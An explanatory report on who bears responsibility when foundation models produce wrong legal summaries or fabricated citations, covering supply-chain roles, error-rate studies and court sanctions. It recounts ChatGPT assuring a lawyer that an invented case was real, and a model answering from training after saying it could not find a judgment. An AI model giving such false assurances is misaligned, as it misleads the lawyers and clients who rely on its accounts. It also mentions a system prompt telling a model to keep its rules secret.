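# Who is responsible when a foundation model is used in regulated legal and financial work

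## What does a regulated workflow with a foundation model in it look like, and who takes part?

Lawyers, banks, insurers and financial advisers now use foundation models to summarise statutes, judgments and regulators' rules. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large AI models, trained on broad data, that companies can adapt to many tasks. Some of the summaries are wrong, and some cite cases that do not exist. Several parties have usually contributed to such an error: the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, the firm that bought the product and the person who relied on the output. Courts, professional bodies, legislators and financial regulators divide the responsibility among them, often under rules older than the technology, and the parties then shift some of it through contracts and insurance.

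Much of this work takes place in regulated workflows, which are sequences of tasks where the law or a professional code determines who may do the work, to what standard, and who is responsible for it. In English litigation, for example, an unauthorised person who carries on "the conduct of litigation", such as by starting a claim on their own responsibility, can commit a criminal offence under the Legal Services Act 2007. Legal advice is less tightly restricted, and in the Court of Appeal case *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), the parties broadly agreed that advising on court proceedings probably falls outside the statutory phrase. A solicitor who gives such advice still works under a professional code, so the workflow is still regulated.

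### From model to legal product

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) uses the term "foundation model" because such a model is incomplete by itself and serves as the common basis for many task-specific models. The paper rejects "general-purpose model" because the phrase does not convey this incompleteness, but the EU AI Act uses nearly the same phrase, "general-purpose AI model".

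An integrator is a company that builds a product on someone else's foundation model. Part of its work is writing the "system prompt", the instructions that the software sends to the model with each question and that take precedence over what the user types. A legal research tool's system prompt might require the model to answer only from supplied passages and to cite each one.

The integrator also connects the model to a legal database. Before the model answers, the software searches the database for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis, which sells a legal AI product called Protégé, presents the technique as a way to keep responses "accurate, grounded, and trustworthy". The model still writes the summary, so it can misstate a correct passage. The last component is the user interface, which has a box for the question,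 a space for the answer and, in a legal product, links to the sources.

CoCounsel Legal, from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, has all of these parts. The company built it with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a software kit for systems that carry out work in several steps, and connected it to its own databases, Westlaw and Practical Law. In the company's announcement (Thomson Reuters, 2026), its technology chief, Joel Hron, credited Claude with the reasoning but said that customers get "a complete, governed system built around that foundation". The company also calls the outputs "the kind you can stake your reputation on". This is sales language, and the reputation at stake is the customer's, but it shows an integrator presenting the reliability of the whole product as its own achievement.

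### One summary's path through the chain

Suppose a lawyer types a question about a new rule into such a tool. The integrator's software runs the search, attaches the system prompt and sends everything to the model, which runs on the computers of the model provider or a cloud company. The model returns a summary. The lawyer reads it, perhaps edits it, and sends it to a client or includes it in a document for a court or regulator.

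The model provider, which trained the model and supplies it to others, knows the most about the model but very little about the lawyer using it. It controls the training, the tests before release and the top layer of instructions. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that providers do not necessarily know all the applications that others will build. What a provider learns after release depends on how the model is hosted and on contract terms. LexisNexis, for example, promises on the product page for *Lexis+ with Protégé* that it does not share user interactions with third parties to improve their products. Law firms have good reason to want that promise, but it may also keep a model provider from learning of a mistake that many users have encountered.

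The integrator picks the model, adds its own instructions, chooses the database and designs the screen. It may use several models at once, so a lawyer may not know whose model produced a given summary. LexisNexis, for example, works with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to LawNext (2026), a legal technology news site. The integrator cannot correct the model's training, and it may never find out what advice the lawyer bases on a summary.

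The law firm is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The EU AI Act's test is whether a party used the system "under its authority", and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies this test to a collection of AI incidents. The firm decides which tool to buy, which staff may use it, what they may use it for, and how much checking they must do. It can try the product but generally cannot read the instructions inside it.

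The lawyer is the professional, a person who works under a licence or professional code. The lawyer is better placed than anyone else in the chain to compare the question, the summary and the rule itself, and can hold the summary back. Verification means checking the output against the original source before relying on it, which may take a few minutes for a single deadline. But the lawyer cannot see the system prompt or know which passages the search missed.

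A client may see only the finished advice and may not know that a model was used. The client could look up the relevant rule, but has paid a lawyer to do that. A court or regulator knows its own rules well and can catch an error, but usually only after receiving the document, when the damage may already have happened.

The hidden layers can change the answer. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models information about a person's demographic group, sometimes in the system prompt, which users don't see, and sometimes in the user's message. The placement systematically changed how the models described people, and it could change how they ranked them for resources. The experiment measured bias, not legal accuracy, so it gives no error rate for a research tool. Users can't rely on asking the tool what its hidden instructions are, because a system prompt that Microsoft suggests to its business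 customers tells the model to decline to reveal its rules.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor has complete knowledge of the system or controls the whole chain. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) says that developers and users often designed older, single-purpose systems together, so both could foresee the likely harms. The developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, is much further removed from the eventual harm. That argument helps the model provider more than the integrator, because a company that sells a legal research tool knows that lawyers will ask the tool about deadlines.

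The roles also overlap. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers and used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations. Many of these organisations hold more than one role, and the researchers warn that responsibility fragments when many of them jointly produce and deploy a system. Their map leaves out private deals, which often settle who pays. Roles can change quickly too. In September 2026 Thomson Reuters announced its own language model, Thomson, and began using it in one function of CoCounsel Legal, which makes the company both integrator and model provider for that function.

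### The late-filing example

The following example is invented. A financial regulator adopts a rule that gives banks 30 days to make a certain filing. A lawyer asks a legal research tool to summarise the rule, and the summary gives the deadline as 60 days. The lawyer passes the summary to a client bank without checking it. The bank's compliance officer, whose job is to see that the bank follows its regulator's rules, relies on the summary. The bank files late and loses $500,000.

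The error in this story is an unsupported citation, a reference to a real source that does not support the claim. The rule exists and a link to it would have worked, so someone has to read the rule to find the mistake about the deadline. A fabricated citation refers to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist, and a search for it by name will often expose it.

The bank is the law firm's injured client, but it is also a regulated firm that broke a rule, and its regulator does not have to consider why it did so.

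### Five kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" has at least five answers here, because different people can ask it for different purposes.

| Kind of responsibility | Who pursues it | Who might answer in the late-filing example | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court sanctions | A judge, for misconduct in a case | Nobody yet; the lawyer, if the 60-day claim goes into a court document | Fine, costs order, removal from the case, dismissal |
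| Professional discipline | The body that licenses or regulates the professional | The lawyer, and in some places the law firm | Reprimand, fine, suspension, loss of licence |
| Regulatory enforcement | The financial regulator | The bank, and possibly a responsible individual there | Penalty, order to fix controls |
| Civil liability to the person harmed | The bank, as the party that lost money | The law firm; perhaps the integrator or model provider | Compensation |
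| Contractual liability between the parties | Whichever party has a contract with the one it blames | The integrator to the law firm; the model provider to the integrator | Refund, damages or indemnity, within the contract's limits |

The last two rows can overlap, since the bank has a contract with its law firm and could sue for breach of contract as well as for negligence. Civil liability is about compensating the person harmed. The contracts further up the chain determine which supplier finally pays.

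One mistake can trigger several of these at once. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, describes a fictional case in *Effective supervision*. A law firm used a template to advise home buyers on leases from a particular developer. The developer changed its standard terms, but nobody updated the template, and the six paralegals who used it did not realise that they also had to read the leases. The partner in charge made no meaningful check, and the firm gave wrong advice for more than five years. The clients received compensation, and a disciplinary tribunal fined the firm £15,000. The case does not involve AI, but it would be much the same if the paralegals had relied on an AI summary instead of the template.

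The tests differ too, so one kind of responsibility can arise without another. The SRA notes that negligence does not always prove a failure of supervision, and that a serious failure of supervision can lead to enforcement even if no client has suffered direct harm. In the late-filing example, a disciplinary body could take no action against a lawyer whose firm must pay the bank in full. If the bank instead noticed the mistake on day 29 and lost nothing, the law firm could still face questions about how it checks its work.

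### The duty that stays put

Lawyers delegated work to other people long before they delegated it to software, and the law has a settled approach to the results. In *Pincay v. Andrews* (2004), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a mistake almost identical to the one in the invented example. A paralegal at a large law firm misread a rule and told the lawyer that the client had 60 days to appeal. That period applied only when the government was a party. It was not, so the client had only 30 days, and the firm missed the deadline.

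A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit first held, by a majority, that the lawyer should not have left the calendar to a paralegal at all, and ordered the appeal dismissed. A larger panel disagreed, reasoning that delegation keeps costs down and that trained specialists may well be more accurate than lawyers who each work out deadlines themselves. But it said that responsibility for an error "falls on the attorney", whoever made it. The court called both the paralegal and the lawyer negligent, and said that the lawyer should have checked the rule before relying on the paralegal's reading.

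The client still kept its appeal because the rules allowed a further 30 days to request an extension, the delay was short and harmed nobody, and the trial judge chose to excuse it. The appeals court added that if the trial judge had refused, it would have struggled to find a reason to reverse that decision. The lawyer is therefore responsible for meeting the duty, but the severity of the consequences can vary.

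A duty of this sort is called non-delegable. Its holder may delegate the work to someone or something else, and usually does, but keeps the duty. The Court of Appeal likewise held in 2026 that staff without authorisation may carry out litigation tasks for a solicitor, who keeps the responsibility and must supervise them properly. Supervision can mean approving each step in advance or, for routine work, holding regular meetings and checking a sample. The SRA has since applied the principle to AI, so an authorised person must keep ultimate responsibility for any legal service delivered with the help of AI.

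Some duties that survive delegation are stricter than others. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance*, a version of Rule 5.3 of the American professional conduct rules, requires supervising lawyers to make "reasonable efforts" to see that a nonlawyer's conduct fits the lawyer's own obligations. A lawyer who makes those efforts might avoid discipline even if a paralegal makes a mistake.

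In the law of negligence, "non-delegable" has a narrower and stricter meaning. The UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a ten-year-old who suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by an outside contractor. A person who takes due care in hiring an independent contractor is ordinarily not liable for the contractor's negligence. A hirer with a non-delegable duty is liable, because the duty extends to "procuring the careful performance of work delegated to others". Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, traced such duties to a prior relationship in which one party personally owes the other protection, but he conceded that English law has no single theory of when they arise. A law firm's duties to a bank are not necessarily all this strict, but the firm can lose the late-filing case without a strict duty because its own lawyer failed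 to read the rule.

A person with a non-delegable duty may still be able to recover the money from someone else. The UK Supreme Court quoted Lord Blackburn's 1881 statement that a person under such a duty may bargain with a contractor for an indemnity, a promise to cover the loss, but cannot use that bargain to escape liability to those injured. The law firm could owe the bank the whole $500,000 and still have a claim against the integrator, if their contract gave it one.

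## How do wrong summaries and invented citations arise, and who could catch them?

A foundation model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far, adds a likely one and repeats. No step checks whether the resulting sentence is true.

Case citations follow a rigid pattern of two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. Training text contains that pattern an enormous number of times but may mention a minor decision only a few times, so a model can learn the pattern very well while learning almost nothing about the decision. When a lawyer asks for authority on an unusual point, the model can fill in each part of the citation with something plausible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case about an injury on a flight, ChatGPT invented a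 case called "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", with a volume and page number, a federal appeals court and a holding that helped the lawyers' client. Each part was plausible given the parts before it. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its main example of fabrication.

The model could instead write that it doesn't know, but it often fails to, partly because of how developers test models. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, points out that the major tests reward right answers without penalising wrong ones. Under that rule, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns a fifth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

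Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested 21 models that had no database to consult. They turned 1,000 American court opinions into lawyers' questions and asked the models for the decisions each court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. The scoring was harsh, because a relevant case counted as a miss if the court had not cited it. But for 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers on this and two related tasks named a specific case or citation. The instructions had told the models to list citations directly, which discourages them from admitting ignorance. Telling models to admit uncertainty reduced fabrication but did not make the citations more accurate.

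### What a legal database changes

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database by keywords or by meaning, which it represents as a list of numbers, and adds the real text it finds to the model's prompt. The prompt then contains the name of a real case, so the most likely next token is often copied from that name.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) points out that every step of this process can introduce errors. The search can miss the rule that decides the question, or return a version the regulator has since replaced. It can find the paragraph with the general rule but miss the one with the exception. The model can also misread a correct passage or add something from its training. *VLAIR* (Vals AI, 2025) reports that in one set of tests, ChatGPT sometimes responded that it could not find a judgment, then answered from its training anyway. Some of these answers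 earned partial credit.

A mistake in the question can lead a tool to a wrong answer. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) asked how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. A lawyer who asks a tool why a filing deadline is 60 days runs the same risk if the deadline is wrong.

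### The errors and who could prevent them

Fabricated citations are the easiest errors to catch. The integrator is best placed to do this because its software can easily look up every citation in the product's own database before the lawyer sees the answer. A lawyer with a subscription can do the same by hand, usually in a minute or two per case. The search has to confirm that the case name and database number belong to the same decision. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case in which a lawyer cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." with a database number that belonged to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

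**False quotations** attribute words to a source that does not contain them. Liu and colleagues describe a plaintiff who quoted a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith litigation from *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain the sentence. An integrator that holds the full text can check the quotation against it automatically, and a lawyer can search the decision for the quoted words.

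**Unsupported citations**, such as the one for the 60-day deadline in the late-filing example, take longer to check. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision for what a person suing for defamation must prove, but the decision did not address that question. The integrator can help by showing the relevant passage beside each statement, but someone who understands the law still has to read it. Checking thirty long judgments might take a day or more.

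**Outdated law** can go unnoticed even when someone reads the cited source carefully. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A summary that still relied on *Chevron* could cite a real case, describe it correctly and give a bank bad advice about challenging its regulator. The model provider cannot solve this through training alone, because the law keeps changing after training ends. The integrator can connect the product to a service that tracks what later courts did to each decision, but that information costs money, and CourtListener, a large free collection of American opinions, does not have it.

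**Omitted exceptions** are even harder to catch. Suppose the rule in the late-filing example gave most banks 30 days but banks with foreign branches only 10. A summary saying "30 days" would match the main paragraph, and a link to that paragraph would seem to confirm it. The integrator could supply the whole rule instead of an extract, which would make each query slower and more expensive. But someone must also know that this bank has foreign branches, and it is the law firm and the bank that have this information.

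The model provider can reduce several of these errors by training the model to decline more questions. The model would then also decline some questions it would have guessed correctly, which makes it look less capable.

The cost of checking also depends on where the user is. In the United States, the official federal system charges by the page and commercial databases routinely charge up to $100 per query, according to Liu and colleagues. Canada has a free database of judgments from all its courts, generally complete since 2001.

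### Error rates of legal research tools

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues carried out the best-known early test of legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, checking whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. The tools made errors on about one in six queries or more. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that general chatbots had failed on 58% to 82% of legal queries in an earlier study by the same group. Retrieval had probably reduced errors a great deal, but the results still contradicted vendors' promises of "hallucination-free" citations. The 2024 figures are now out of date because the companies have changed their products and the models behind them.

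In July 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, put 200 questions on American law to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions over two weeks, using any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The human lawyers scored 71%, according to a news report on the website Xira. The legal products beat ChatGPT by six points on the quality of their sources. Scores were an average of 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

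These scores are not error rates, because a short, correct answer could lose marks by leaving out part of the reference answer. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and received fewer zeros. Vendors could also withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The published scores may therefore make the industry's tools look better than they are. The lawyers' score still matters when judging responsibility, because a firm that avoids AI also relies on research that contains mistakes.

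In a 2026 study, Das and colleagues tested eight systems, which combined two search methods with four models, on 317 questions about the GDPR and a national civil code. Depending on the system, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. GPT-5 with a keyword search made an average of 18 claims per answer on the GDPR questions. Only 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but 20% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

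When the researchers paired GPT-5 with a search by meaning instead, that 20% rose to 36%. But some unsupported claims may be true, and the second system contradicted the evidence in fewer answers, 5% against 11%. The search method, which the integrator usually chooses, therefore changed both the number and the kind of errors. None of the four models is current, so the comparison between designs is more useful than the rates.

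Liu and colleagues measured fabricated citations separately. They gave 92 drafting requests to each of eight models that free ChatGPT had used by default between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false, compared with 1.23% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, many of them less well known, so lawyers have more to check. These results show that a newer model isn't always safer, although they don't cover the current models.

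Fabrications are also a small part of the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models cited 5,140 legal provisions. 53.2% of the citations were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that does not exist. A search by name would have caught only the last group. The best model, GPT-5.4, was right 90.3% of the time and the worst 23.1%. An AI system did the grading, and its warnings about bad citations agreed with a legal team's checks in 91% of sampled cases.

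### How often the newest models guess

The most recent figures do not come from legal tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in six fields, including law. It defines a model's "hallucination rate" as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore leaves out every question the model answered correctly. In November 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

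The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 20 has a rate of 60%. One that answers only 30 correctly and guesses wrongly on 7 of the other 70 has a rate of 10%. The second model makes fewer mistakes but is much less useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, answering 79% of questions correctly.

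For a legal tool, the hallucination rate matters most when the database search finds nothing useful and the model must either guess or report that it has no answer. Companies also use "hallucination rate" for different measurements, so a law firm comparing products needs to know what each figure counts. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a rate of 4.2% and later the same day 2%.

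### Whether fabrication is foreseeable

Lawyers in the first wave of cases often argued that they did not know AI could invent decisions. Restrepo and colleagues respond with a deliberately simplified mathematical model. Real foundation models have many "attention heads", the components that decide how much weight each earlier token receives. Theirs has one. It also sorts all text into four categories, and the researchers chose the numbers that represent each:

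- neutral facts: (0.4, −0.3)
- correct law: (0.8, 0)
- an unsettled legal question: (−0.2, −0.2)
- legal falsehood: (0.9, 0.5)

At each step the head takes a weighted average of everything so far, which gives two numbers. For each category, it multiplies these by the category's own two numbers and adds the products. It then outputs the category with the highest total. Given a prompt of two facts and two unsettled questions, the model repeats two facts and then produces six pieces of correct law. By then the average is about (0.590, −0.107). Correct law scores 0.8 × 0.590 = 0.472 and falsehood scores 0.9 × 0.590 − 0.5 × 0.107 = 0.477, so the next piece is a fabrication.

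This illustrates why a lawyer shouldn't check only the first few paragraphs and trust the rest. It does not show that commercial models fail this way, because the switch from correct law to falsehood depends on the chosen numbers. If the first number for falsehood were 0.7 instead of 0.9, falsehood would never overtake correct law. Restrepo and colleagues also identify the unsettled question as the main cause of instability, but in their example it delays the switch. With the same four facts and no unsettled question, the fabrication would come after four pieces of correct law instead of six.

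Nobody can use the one-head model to predict when a particular product will invent a case. But a risk can be foreseeable even if nobody can calculate it, and the measured error rates are much better evidence than the model that this risk is foreseeable. They also put model providers and integrators on notice, not only lawyers. Warren (2025), writing for Thomson Reuters in *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings*, accepted that no generative AI tool will always be accurate and left the checking to the lawyer.

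### The arithmetic of thirty citations

A low error rate per citation can produce a high error rate per document. If a document has 30 citations and each has a 1% chance of being fabricated, the chance of at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. A check that catches 90% of fabrications cuts the risk per citation to 0.1% and the risk per document to about 3%.

The same calculation with two of the rates that Liu and colleagues measured gives:

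| Fabrication rate per citation | No check | Check catches half | Check catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustration) | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 1.23% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1, 2025) | 87% | 63% | 18% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. They can cluster, because one difficult question may cause errors in several citations, and the same number of errors then falls in fewer documents. Warren describes a Virginia case in which one person's filings contained 42 citations to authorities that did not exist. The GDPR test allows a rough comparison. With 18 claims per answer and an error rate of 1.5%, independent errors would affect about 24% of answers, and the measured figure was 20%.

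AI checkers do not yet reliably catch 90% of errors. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and added false AI-written case summaries. GPT-5, with search tools, caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its warnings were correct. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of warnings in ordinary work, where errors are rarer than in the test.

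GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented decisions, but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Gaps in the databases also caused false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of the 132 genuine citations in the test that a CourtListener lookup could not find. An integrator with a complete commercial database could avoid many of these mistakes and run the check before the lawyer sees the answer.

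## Whom do courts punish when a filing cites cases that do not exist?

When a court filing cites an invented case, the judge usually penalises the lawyers who wrote or signed the filing, and sometimes their firm. Courts do this under powers that are much older than ChatGPT and depend mostly on who submitted the filing, not on how that person wrote it.

### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most documents in US federal trial courts. A lawyer who signs or submits one certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer also certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them and that it has no improper purpose. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma's *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*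 (2026), a notice from one judge's chambers, states that people without lawyers make the same certification.

A lawyer who honestly believes a fake case is real can still break the rule by not looking it up, because the rule requires a reasonable inquiry. The judge may sanction any lawyer, law firm or party responsible for the violation. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, a firm shares responsibility for violations by its partners, associates and employees. The sanction must be no more than is needed to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position.

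Rule 11 does not cover appeals or motions about discovery, the stage when the parties exchange evidence. Judges can then use their inherent powers, which courts have without any statute, to control their own proceedings. These powers reach further than Rule 11 but usually require bad faith or something close to it. Appeals courts also have their own rules. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which covers 19 US matters and is published by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, includes appeals court orders under Appellate Rule 38, on frivolous appeals, and Appellate Rule 46, on the discipline of lawyers.

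### *Mata v. Avianca* and the cost of covering up

The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, traced the problem to a "first high-profile incident" in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to research a reply, and a colleague signed it.

In March 2023 Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find seven of the decisions in the reply. The judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. They filed what looked like extracts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case, and it had answered yes. Mata's lawyers began to admit the truth only on 25 May, after Castel ordered one of them to explain why he should not face sanctions.

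In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the six judges whom ChatGPT had named as authors of the fake opinions. *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (Ambrogi, 2023) reports that Castel wrote that sanctions might not have been necessary if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca questioned the cases.

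The later conduct also made the penalty lawful. In New York's federal courts, a judge who raises Rule 11 without giving the lawyer a chance to withdraw the document must find subjective bad faith before imposing sanctions. Carelessness in March would probably not have met that test. Castel found bad faith in the lawyers' "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements".

Other courts have since done the same. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief. The lawyer did not mention AI in her first explanation. The court fined her $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

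In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration case, a lawyer told the Ninth Circuit three times that his side had not used AI, then said it might have. The court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined each $2,500.

Some lawyers removed the evidence of the error without correcting it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the lawyer deleted the fake cases from his briefs but left the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The judge called this a "coverup". The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) records that the defendants found fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction the next day. According to the commentator Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the correction removed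 the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

Honesty often helps but does not guarantee leniency. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware imposed no sanction on a lawyer who "took full responsibility for his mistakes". In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit accepted that a court-appointed lawyer had responded promptly and candidly, but still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. All the cases he cited were real, but three quotations were invented and he had misstated two holdings. A lawyer could therefore also be sanctioned for putting the 60-day claim from the late-filing example in a brief, because it is a false statement about a real rule.

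Courts can punish lawyers for fake citations without deciding whether AI was involved. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (2026), two Tennessee lawyers filed briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. They refused to answer the Sixth Circuit's questions about how they had prepared the briefs and called its order void. In an opinion by Judge John Bush, the court fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal and double costs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court made no finding that they had used AI. The court held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its origin.

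### How courts divide the blame

Several lawyers often work on a single filing. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a partner at the firm defending Alabama's former prisons chief used ChatGPT to find citations for two motions, and two other lawyers signed them. The motions concerned discovery, so the judge, Anna Manasco, relied on the court's inherent powers. She publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. In her view, reprimands and modest fines had not been enough to deter lawyers.

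Most judges instead give the heaviest penalty to the person who used the tool. In a patent case brought by Lexos, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) held that all five lawyers who signed had violated Rule 11. It set penalties "proportionate to their role in the violations" and did not penalize one of the five. The table lists the amounts, reported in Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026), with those from other cases.

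| Case | Lawyer who used the AI tool | Others who signed or filed | Law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming, 2025 | $3,000, removed from the case | $1,000 each | None recorded |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California, 2025 | No individual penalty | No individual penalty | Two firms pay $31,100 together |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, 2025 | Reprimand, removal, bar referral | The same | Released |
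| Lifetime Well case, Pennsylvania, 2026 | $4,000 | In breach, but no fine | None recorded |
| Lexos case, Kansas, 2026 | $5,000, lost permission to appear | $3,000 each for two; one released | None recorded |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Mississippi, 2026 | $2,500 and $3,500, barred for two years | $1,000 each, removed from the case | None recorded |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, Delaware, 2026 | $2,500 | None recorded | No penalty |

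Local counsel cause the most disagreement. A lawyer from another state can get permission to appear in a single case, known as admission *pro hac vice*, but generally needs a local lawyer to appear too. The local lawyer may receive the document shortly before the deadline and sign it without doing any of the research, but the signature carries the same certification as if they had done it.

In *Withers*, a legal-fee dispute between a lawyer and a Mississippi city, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case after both sides cited cases that AI had invented. She did so even though both sides had corrected their filings before the hearing. One out-of-state lawyer had used AI to draft, and her opponent had used it for research. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) reports that the two local lawyers admitted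 signing without checking the sources. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* quotes Aycock's criticism of the lawyers' "practice of blindly relying on technology".

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, sparing the local lawyer. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. In the Lifetime Well case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania also fined only the New York lawyer responsible for the draft, although local counsel had signed without reading the cited cases. In *Withers*, by contrast, the two local lawyers who signed without checking were each fined $1,000 and lost their places in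 the case.

**Supervisors** usually cannot shift the blame to the people they supervise. The lawyer who signed the *Leiske* brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, but he was the one who had to pay. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit held that relying on "staff" to supervise the AI output did not meet the lawyer's obligations. In *Pincay v. Andrews*, too, the lawyer remained responsible for a paralegal's misreading of a deadline. In the Lifetime Well case, the judge criticised the New York lawyer for dismissing a new lawyer over the mistake instead of treating it as a lesson.

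Courts differ on whether to punish the firm as well as the lawyer, although Rule 11 presumes that firms share responsibility unless there are exceptional circumstances. Judge Castel found no such circumstances in *Mata* and made the firm jointly liable. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Manasco accepted that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent misuse and released it. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that the judge in *Leiske* also chose not to penalise the firm. In December 2025, however, an Illinois state court ordered a firm to pay $50,000 and the individual lawyer $10,000, according to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*.

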